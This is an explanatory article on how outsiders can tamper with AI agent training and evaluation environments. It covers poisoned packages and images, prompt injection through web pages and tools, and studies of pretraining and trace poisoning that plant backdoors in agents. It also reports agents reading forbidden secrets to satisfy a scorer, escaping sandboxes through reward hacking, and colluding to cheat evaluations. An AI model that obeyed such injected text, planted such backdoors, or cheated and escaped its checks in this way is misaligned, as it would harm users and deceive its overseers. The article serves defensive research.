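# Protecting agent training and evaluation environments from outside tampering

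## What an agent environment is made of and who outside can change it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, calling tools and reading web pages, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Developers train and test agents in environments. An environment is everything the agent acts on, including the tasks, tools, files, network services and scoring rule. Very little of it comes from the developer alone. Volunteers write tasks, strangers maintain the software packages, and companies outside the project run the websites that the agent reads. Some of these people, or anyone who takes over their accounts, can change what the agent encounters. Such a change can teach a model a hidden behaviour, raise or lower a test result, or give an intruder the developer's passwords.

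A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from a fresh start to a score. A trace is the record of what the agent observed and did in a run. An outsider is a person, organisation or other agent with no authorised control over the run. Even an honest maintainer of a popular package is an outsider.

### One coding task from start to score

Suppose an agent's task is to repair a date parser in a small Python library. *ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes this kind of task as a user's instruction plus an isolated environment with its own files, repositories and running services, which the agent changes over many turns. Harbor, a widely used framework for running such tasks, gives these parts a standard layout, and its *Task Structure* shows where each part comes from.

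The task text is a plain file that the agent reads as its instructions. If the developer took the task from a public collection, the contributor, the collection's host, or anyone who stole either one's password could have altered it. These collections have many contributors. Terminal-Bench (2025), a set of command-line tasks from the team that later made Harbor, had 100 on GitHub, and its users found several problems in the tasks, though nothing suggests malice. If the date-parser task quotes a public bug report, the person who filed the report also wrote part of the instructions.

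To give the agent a computer, the harness (the program that starts the run and passes commands between model and machine) launches a container, an isolated system that starts from a saved disk image. Images are built in layers. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that students set, a base image supplies the general system and a second layer adds the software for one task. Whoever publishes a base image can change the bottom layer of every image built on it.

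A developer can refer to a base image by tag or by digest. A tag is a name that the publisher can later point at a different image. A digest is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from a file's contents. Any change to the file gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a set of robot-control tests, pins every base image to a fixed tag or digest so that each run uses identical software. Only the digest guarantees this. But a digest ensures only that the image is the same, so a developer who pins a poisoned image gets the same poisoned image every time.

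The date parser also needs Python packages, which come from a package registry, a public download service such as PyPI. The developer installs packages when building the image, the harness may install more when it sets up the agent, the agent may fetch a library partway through the task, and the scorer often needs its own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the outsiders who pose a threat: a maintainer who ships a malicious update, someone who has broken into a maintainer's account, and a stranger who uploads a package under a nearly identical name. How much the developer trusts a package's publisher depends on which versions the developer accepts. An example scoring script in Harbor's documentation requests one package at an exact version and another at any version above a certain number, so whoever publishes the next release of the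 second package chooses the code that gets installed.

While working, the agent may look up date formats on the web or call a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. A Harbor container has full internet access unless the task's author restricts it. So the owner of a site, anyone who can post a comment on it, and the operator of a tool can all put text in front of the model. That text arrives through the same channel as the instructions, which makes prompt injection possible, where an agent obeys text in a page or tool output as if it were an instruction. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation between instructions and other text, and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. According to *ToolHazard*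 (2026), for prompt injection to work, the attacker must be able to write somewhere in the environment that the agent later reads, such as an email, a document, a database record or a tool's output.

The scorer runs after the agent stops. In Harbor it is a script that runs the tests and writes a number to a reward file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The documentation advises task authors to have this script install whatever the tests require, which gives package publishers another chance to run code, this time during scoring. Some tasks use a second model as judge, so they also depend on a model provider and a secret key. In May 2026 Harbor (2026) added an option to run the scorer in a separate sandbox (a restricted machine or container meant to confine an agent's actions). Unless task authors choose this option, the scorer runs on the machine the agent has just used.

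The last part is the trace, which *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines as a sequence of observations and actions, $\tau = \{(o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)\}$. Developers increasingly have a strong "teacher" model do the tasks and then train a cheaper "student" model to imitate its traces. An outsider can therefore corrupt the training data without access to the training files. If a web page misleads the teacher at step seven, the trace records both the page and the bad action, and the student learns to respond to the page in the same way.

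### Training and testing with the same parts

Besides imitating traces, the other main way to train an agent is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks many times, the scorer gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A test uses the same parts but doesn't adjust the model. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for sharing environments, calls RL environments and agent tests "basically the same thing (dataset + harness + scoring rules)".

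Environments are now routinely used for both evaluation and training. Harbor's *Motivation* describes its developers' surprise when people ran RL on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark, or used it to generate training traces. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how to load Harbor tasks into a training library, and Meridian Labs' *Task Format* maps the same files onto a testing tool. In *OpenFinGym* (2026), a collection of finance tasks, a single scoring process can serve tests, RL and trace collection at once. *WebAnything* (2026) uses one browser harness both to gather training data and to evaluate the resulting models.

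This saves work, and it means developers test a model under the conditions it trained in. It also means that one altered part reaches both sides. If a package update made the date-parser scorer accept a wrong answer, training would reward the wrong answer and the test would then certify it. (That is a deduction from the shared design and describes no known incident.)

RL can also strengthen the effects of tampering at an earlier stage. The usual worry is a backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a cue, called the trigger, is present. Boisvert and colleagues define it as a policy in which the agent, given an observation $o$, follows a malicious policy $\pi^{\dagger}(o)$ if $o$ contains the trigger and its normal policy $\pi^{*}(o)$ otherwise. They measure the attack success rate, which is the share of tasks in which the agent performs the attacker's chosen action, and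 the ordinary task success rate. A backdoor is stealthy when both rates are high.

Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned examples to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to call a tool that an attacker controls. After this training, the attack success rate was only 0–0.2%, so a routine check would probably miss the backdoor. But the attacker can make the tool always return correct answers, so runs that call it get more reward than runs in which the model works alone. Reinforcement learning (RL) then raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and to 13–30% on held-out ones. The title calls the RL "benign" because Zhang didn't change the RL data, the reward or the training loop. That is slightly inaccurate, because the attacker controlled the tool throughout, and the tool is part of the environment.

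Older RL research used the phrase "environment poisoning" for attacks on a formal model, in which an environment has a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each step. Attackers in that literature falsified the reward or altered the transitions. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (2021), Xu, Wang and colleagues described an attacker who altered the transitions, making small changes at intervals during training until an agent pursuing its own reward settled on behaviour the attacker had chosen. They argued that an attacker can usually change an agent's surroundings but often can't reach its rewards, for instance when a robot computes them from sealed internal sensors. Boisvert and colleagues use the phrase for web pages and tool outputs that mislead a teacher while it collects traces. In both uses, the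 term means changing an environment so that an agent trained in it learns what the attacker wants.

### Four questions about an attacker

A threat model states what an attacker can do. Without one, people discussing security tend to switch between assuming the attacker is a hobbyist with a blog and assuming it is an intruder with full control of the servers. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals, and by the stage of learning when the attack occurs. The same classification works for environments.

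An attacker may control one comment on one page, a package that thousands of containers install, or the entire environment, including the reward.

In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system and a black-box attacker knows almost nothing. Boisvert and colleagues assume an attacker in between, who knows the format of the observations and the list of actions the agent can take, but not the model's weights or the details of the training run. This is a modest assumption for public benchmarks, since their formats are public.

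Of the goals attackers might have in this setting, researchers study planting a behaviour most closely, but a vendor might prefer to raise a score and a rival to lower one. Others just want access, since runs need keys to paid services. Harbor's hosted version keeps the model provider's keys out of the container by default, although users can choose to put them in.

Tampering takes effect at different times depending on what the attacker changes. A poisoned image takes effect before the run begins, a web page during the run, and a test dependency at the end. Backdoors are harder for the attacker because they require two opportunities, one to plant the behaviour and another to show the trigger. An attacker who controls a web page can get both if the page corrupts the agent's teacher and the agent later returns to it.

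| Entry point | Outsiders who can change it | What the change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Site owners, people who post on the site | The agent's observations and the traces that record them |
| Tools | Operators of tool servers, authors of shared plug-ins | Tool outputs, and sometimes code beside the agent |
| Packages | Maintainers, account thieves, publishers of look-alike names | Code in the image, the run and the scorer |
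| Shared servers | Other users and other agents | Files that later runs read |
| Suppliers | Sellers of tasks, data, simulators or base models | Potentially everything, including the reward |

These rows rest on different kinds of evidence. The evidence on tools includes real-world findings. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET saw a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. This measures the bad tools on offer, but not how many reached anyone's training runs. On a shared server, the outsider can be another agent, as happened in the 2026 incident reported in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations in lead-up to Hugging Face*.

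Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints from suppliers can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Sometimes the supplier is also the customer. *Bait* (2026) considers RL as a paid service, where the customer supplies the environment and the reward, and the provider trains the model without controlling either.

### Tampering, cheating and escape

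In outside tampering, an outsider changes what the agent encounters. It is easy to confuse with two other failures in which the agent itself misbehaves.

A model cheats its scorer when it gets the reward without doing the task properly, with no outsider involved. In *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 had to replace a leaked credential. In 11 of 24 runs, the agent opened another service's secrets file, which the rules forbade but a scorer that checked only the final state would have missed. Restating the rule at the relevant step reduced the count to 0 of 24. A reminder to the agent can't repair a package that an outsider has replaced, but some defences work against both cheating and tampering. In another of Ghosh's tasks, the scorer compares the hash of every test file with the original, so it detects an edit by either the agent or an intruder.

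Escape means the agent gets out of its sandbox and acts on systems it was never meant to touch. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional benchmark to distinguish escape from other problems. The agent in the example might manipulate the scoring, or it might escape by breaking out of its container and reading the answers from the host machine. Separately, the outside sources it consults might leak the answers or return hostile data.

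These overlap in real incidents. *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* (Paganini, 2026) attributes one escape, in which agents reached the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to reward hacking (cheating a scorer). An agent that has left its own sandbox is also an outsider to every other sandbox. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a report that ties OpenAI agents to more than 2,000 new packages on RubyGems, the Ruby package registry. If the report is right, agents were adding packages to the kind of registry that supplies containers.

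A container that can download files can also send data out, because each download requires a request, and the request's address, headers and any body can hold data. The same connection can therefore bring in a bad package and send out a stolen key. Under Harbor's *Network Policy*, an author can limit the agent to a list of approved hosts, and the worked example includes PyPI. The list names hosts rather than particular paths on them, so it cannot by itself allow reading from a host while blocking sending to it. The restrictions may also start after packages have been installed. When Prime Intellect's software runs Harbor tasks, set-up stays online and the restrictions begin just before the agent does, so a package from the open registry can already be inside the container when its network is shut off. Ghosh's agents send their requests to a proxy that records each one and forwards nothing.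 This blocks traffic in both directions while the agent works, but it also leaves the agent without the live web.

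## Web pages scraped for training: from expired domains to agent backdoors

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, most of it copied from public web pages. Developers train it to act in environments later. Anyone who owns a web page, or can write on one, might therefore influence an agent without touching any environment. To do so, they must get text into the collection, and its effect must last until the model is running commands. In 2023, researchers showed how to get text into the collection. Evidence on whether the effect lasts in agents came in 2026.

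### Pages that change between listing and download

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset, and studied the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could alter the dataset, and found two ways to do it.

Some image datasets are too large, or too awkward legally, to hand out as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions and each user downloads the pictures. Domain names are leased, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the domain and put a different picture at the old address. The list still looks the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different content.

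It was cheap. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy domains hosting 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. A budget of $1,000 went further:

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
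| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older URL lists generally include more expired domains, but even a new list can include some. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

To find out whether people still downloaded from these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, returned "not found" errors, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label 60% of the time.

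Attackers can also time an edit to a scheduled snapshot. Training sets use Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, and the snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will probably never reach a training set. But an edit made shortly before an article's turn stays in that snapshot for good, even if a volunteer later removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. They estimated from past edit records, without editing anything themselves, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They don't expect anyone to reach that figure, since it doesn't account for limits on how fast an account can edit or bans on abusive addresses. Of 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one.

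To check whether anyone had already bought up domains to do this, the researchers searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In CC-3M they found one, owned by a speculator who was serving adverts. In LAION-400M they found none, but this is fairly weak evidence, because they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains that hosted at least one altered image.

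After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets published a cryptographic hash for each image, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check stops split-view poisoning for anyone who runs it, but it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors reviewed it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness.

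None of this helps much with Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages where developers get much of their pretraining text, because there is no trusted original to compare a page against.

### Does a bigger dataset dilute the poison?

For years, researchers measured poison as a percentage of the training data. This made large datasets seem safe, because even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, which is a lot for one person to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also included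 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers scored it by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the effect stayed about the same while the percentage fell more than twentyfold. This is possibly because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

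The pattern held in two smaller tests. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The "250 documents" experiment supports much less than the claim readers often take from it, that 250 web pages can corrupt any model in any way. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the behaviour survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they write that they demonstrate no end-to-end attack. In the language-switching test, continued training on clean text gradually weakened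 the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

The researchers also put the documents straight into the training set, whereas an outsider has to get them past a crawler and several filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text left in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. When they swapped those comments for their own text on saved copies of the pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

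$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, landing 250 documents takes roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible for automated posting. They simulated this without posting anything on live sites, and sites that block bots would lower the odds.

The two studies are also hard to combine, because the 0.13% describes readable questions and answers, while much of each document in Souly's experiment was random tokens, which a quality filter would presumably reject more often. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, this removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of false claims written as ordinary prose. Poison that reads like normal writing is the more serious threat, and the next experiment used this kind.

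### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether text on web pages used for pretraining could make a finished agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, at most 0.1% of it poisoned, then trained each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the backdoor's effect can change long after training ends.

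The attacker in this experiment can only add documents at random positions in the pretraining text. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, the system prompt, the tools, or the chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply). The researchers therefore kept the template they would later use out of every poisoned document.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name. A user at that company might easily type such a path, so the attacker only has to plant the behaviour and doesn't need a way to deliver the trigger.

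The backdoor survived later training on clean data. It was mostly hidden after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, taught it that format, and the backdoor then appeared. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger, the attack success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning. It was 91.3% after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. A plausible explanation is that the clean data never contained the trigger, so it didn't teach the model to respond to it differently. Reinforcement learning had little effect here, whereas it strengthened the backdoor in Zhang's experiment.

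These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers argue that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a popular product, but the resulting rate is higher than the chance of harm on any one occasion. The table gives both measures after the final stage, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets where the spread was large.

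| Model size | Ordinary trigger, once in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare string, once in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Even with a single attempt, the largest model ran the attacker's command about half the time when a user mentioned the kind of path that served as the trigger. A developer running the usual tests would see nothing wrong, because the poisoned models never produced the command on ordinary prompts and their general ability was unchanged. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned model averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, compared with 58.3%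 for a clean model.

Success rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. They are extrapolating from three small models, and with the ordinary trigger, the results for the two smallest overlap from run to run. All three sizes also trained on the same text, so the experiment shows only the effect of increasing model size with the data held fixed. Graf and colleagues found the reverse trend when they trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one brand to another. Instruction tuning removed more of the bias from the larger models. Perhaps later training can correct a preference that is always active more easily than a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered. No one has tested this explanation directly, and it would be rash to extend either trend to a model hundreds of times larger.

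Poisoned documents that stated the behaviour as a rule, in ordinary technical prose such as a runbook or a note on a code change, worked far better than documents that demonstrated it. The demonstrations were imitation chat logs in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. This is the most surprising result, because demonstrations look much more like what the agent will later see. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, statements reached 92.7% after all training and demonstrations 3.2%. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

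Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of reply, which later chat training overwrites, while a statement teaches something more like a belief about what the situation calls for. On this account, clean training shows the agent how to use its tools but doesn't correct the false belief. This fits the results, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. The stated documents came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20, so variety may explain part of the gap. The finding is bad for defenders whatever the cause, because a filter can search for stray chat markers much more easily than for a false sentence in a plausible manual.

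At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the researchers used about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times Souly's 250. They tested smaller amounts only with the rare string, on the 4-billion-parameter model, in single runs. With 2,500 documents, the finished agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. At a rate of 0.01%, which is at least ten times as many documents, it did so on 0.8%, so the numbers at this level are mostly noise. Both were still above the 0% measured without the trigger. If Graf's 0.13% success rate applied here, placing 500,000 documents through comment sections would take close to 400 million attempts. The odds would be different for an attacker who owned websites, but neither study measured them.

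The clean training was also small, with 200 single-step tasks for reinforcement learning. A commercial developer's reinforcement learning would be far longer. The planted command was a fixed string, so it remains open whether poisoned web pages could teach an agent something that depends on context, such as inserting a suitable flaw into whatever code it is editing. Since nobody can guarantee clean pretraining data, Hu and colleagues think the most practical defence is to check an agent's commands before they run.

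### Campaigns against AI crawlers

Everything described so far took place on researchers' own copies of the data. People have also been trying to spoil training data on the open web, but their aims are much better known than their results.

Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that supplies links to corrupted data and asks website owners to hide them in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. On the project's site, the organisers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous insider claimed that the members work for major US AI companies and that the data is code containing logic errors and other bugs. Futurism reports no measured effect on any model and notes that it is unclear how many sites will join or how easily AI companies can filter out the data.

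According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, Poison Fountain was inspired by an October 2025 paper showing that only a few malicious documents are needed, a description that matches the work of Souly and colleagues. That finding doesn't carry over very well to a stream of varied buggy code, which teaches no single thing. Souly's documents all taught the same link between one trigger and one behaviour, and that repetition is presumably why so few were enough. When a user called atomic128 posted *Poison Fountain* on the forum Hacker News, a commenter raised much the same objection, and several others expected existing filters to catch the material. One commenter disagreed and posted a sample of plausible code whose errors a reader could easily miss. Nobody in the thread had tested the material on a model.

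Some site owners have a more immediate complaint, which is that crawlers overload their servers. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes Nepenthes, a program that leads crawlers into an endless maze of pages and can feed them gibberish. Its creator began work on it after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site. He can see for himself that it wastes crawlers' time, but any damage to a model would show up, if at all, inside a company that has no reason to announce it.

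DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) tracked how many articles from the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish Russian propaganda, reached Common Crawl's archive. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab predicts that this will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count comes from the raw archive, before any developer's filters. Souly's threshold was for 250 copies of one trick, so it can't be used to judge whether 40,000 varied articles are enough.

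The most vivid stories are about search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a web page ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, all of it invented. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. That is much too fast for pretraining, so despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching the live web. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning. In the article's main example, misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This also affected search results, and it doesn't show that anything changed inside a model.

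The search route may matter more for agents. An attacker needs one page, and the attack works within a day and bypasses every filter that a developer applies to pretraining text. An agent that searches the web during a run can pick up false text directly, including when its developer is saving the trace to train the next model.

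## Poisoned pages and tools during the collection of training traces

A prompt injection normally stops working once someone removes it from the page. But if a developer recorded traces while it was there, a student model trained on those traces may keep following the injected instructions.

Boisvert and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, tested this in *Malice in Agentland*, which they published in October 2025 and have since revised. They presented it at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026.

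### Three places to plant a backdoor

The attacker wants a student model whose weights, $\theta'$, hold two policies at once:

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the trigger, and $\pi^{\dagger}$ and $\pi^{\star}$ are again the malicious and normal policies.

Boisvert and colleagues describe three threat models, which differ in what the attacker controls. In TM1, direct data poisoning, the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies finished traces. At one step in each, an observation containing the trigger, $o^{\dagger}$, comes with a malicious action, $a^{\dagger}$. In TM2, the backdoored base model, the attacker publishes a model with the backdoor already in it, and the developer trains that model further on clean data. (One passage in the appendix still labels this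 experiment TM3.)

In TM3, environment poisoning, the attacker controls only a page or tool output that the teacher encounters, not the dataset or the model. The poisoned observation $o^{\dagger} = (o, t, j)$ combines the ordinary content $o$, the trigger $t$, and an injected instruction $j$. The attacker chooses $j$ so that the teacher, following its own policy $\pi_{\sigma}$, will very probably respond with $a^{\dagger}$. The teacher thus generates the poisoned example itself, and the developer's software adds it to the dataset.

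TM3 requires the least access but depends the most on chance. For the attack to work, the attacker has to fool a strong model, the resulting trace has to pass the developer's quality checks, and the trained student model has to encounter the trigger again.

### A compromised tool and a compromised web page

The researchers used two public benchmarks. One of them, τ-Bench, tests customer-service agents, which look up orders and change addresses through tools while a second model plays the customer. For their clean data, they had Qwen 2.5 72B attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each and kept about 4,000 successful runs. For TM3, they collected a set of the same size while the attacker controlled one of the tools. This tool looked like a routine compliance log, but its output contained an instruction to send the customer's personal details to an outside server.

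WebArena tests agents that browse websites. The teacher had no set tasks in this setting. Instead, hundreds of explorer agents, each assigned a different personality, browsed the sites. Every four steps, up to forty, another model read a summary of an explorer's actions and wrote a goal that would explain them. A third model scored how well the steps fitted the goal, and only high-scoring traces went into the dataset. All three roles used Llama 3.1 70B. On some pages, the attacker added text that human visitors couldn't see but agents reading the page's structure could. To poison the dataset, the text had to persuade the explorer to leak its goal, and the resulting trace had to look sensible to both other models.

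The researchers trained a student on each dataset and then put the same injected text in front of it during test tasks.

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Poisoned samples | 200 of about 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Test | 115 tasks, three times each | 165 tasks, twice each |
| Task success before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |
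| Attack success before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after training | 100% | 91.7% |

The 5% and 2.3% are shares of the finished dataset. An attacker would also need to know how many pages or tools they would have to control on the real web and how often a teacher would ignore the injection, which these figures don't measure. The researchers ran everything in simulated environments, so the experiment shows what happens once poisoned traces are in the dataset, but not how likely they are to get there. The teachers were open models from 2024, and a current one may well ignore an injection that fooled them.

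### How much of this is ordinary prompt injection?

Boisvert and colleagues acknowledge that small models often follow injected instructions without special training, and they address this objection by reporting attack success rates from before training. The untrained τ-Bench student followed the injection in 17% of tasks and the untrained WebArena student in 41%. Training on poisoned traces made both far more likely to follow it.

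The researchers showed that an attacker can make a model much more vulnerable to one particular injection, which is a narrower result than the formal definition suggests. The definition separates the trigger $t$ from the instruction $j$, so an attacker could later use a harmless-looking cue that contains no instructions. In the experiment, the injected text served as the trigger. The researchers didn't test whether a student trained this way would leak data in response to a harmless-looking cue, or whether it had become more obedient to injections in general.

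That still helps the attacker, but less than a hidden switch would. Anyone who controls a page when the student visits it could attack the student directly, without poisoning the traces first. On WebArena, a direct attack would have worked two times in five, and the poisoned traces slightly more than doubled the odds. On τ-Bench, they multiplied the odds by nearly six.

Training on any traces, even clean ones, might also explain part of the increase. A small model trained on thousands of traces makes tool calls more reliably, so it may carry out injected tool calls more reliably too. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test the injection on a student trained only on clean traces, and they report no such test. Clean training is unlikely to account for most of the jump from 17% to 100%, but the figures don't rule out a sizeable contribution, particularly on WebArena,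 where the untrained student could do almost none of the tasks.

The claim that the backdoor hides behind better performance has a related problem. The main table compares each poisoned student with the same model before any training, and task success on τ-Bench nearly doubles. But a developer who trains on 4,000 successful runs would expect a big improvement. A more useful baseline is a student trained on clean runs, which scored 41.7% on τ-Bench according to an appendix. The student trained on runs from the poisoned environment scored 43.8%, so the poison did no visible harm on that benchmark. Students of the same size trained on directly poisoned data scored between 35.4% and 39.1%, a little below the clean student, but each figure has an error of about 2.6 points, so chance could explain much of the gap. The tables don't include a clean-trained student for WebArena.

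### How many poisoned samples it takes

The researchers looked for the smallest effective dose only in TM1, where they could choose exactly how many samples to insert. They used an innocuous passage as the trigger, so these results concern a true backdoor.

| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Share of clean data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
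| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Just above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On τ-Bench, the backdoor almost never worked with 80 poisoned samples but almost always worked with 100. Boisvert and colleagues think this resembles Souly's finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough regardless of the dataset's size. Their experiment can't confirm this for agents, because they kept the amount of clean data constant, so the number of poisoned samples and their share of the dataset rose together.

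Model size made a difference only for the smallest student. With 5% of the τ-Bench data poisoned, the backdoor worked 47% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter student and more than 99% of the time in students of 7, 14 and 32 billion. The smallest student also tended to show the behaviour only on the kind of task it had trained on. After training on retail traces poisoned at the same 5% rate, it leaked data in only 1% of airline tasks, compared with 82% for the 7-billion-parameter student. These results don't suggest that larger students are safer, although a 32-billion-parameter model is still well short of the frontier.

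The kind of trigger mattered more than its length. At a 5% rate on WebArena, a trigger of ordinary prose worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length. The prose trigger is also harder for defenders to find, since odd strings are much easier to search for than sentences about website accessibility.

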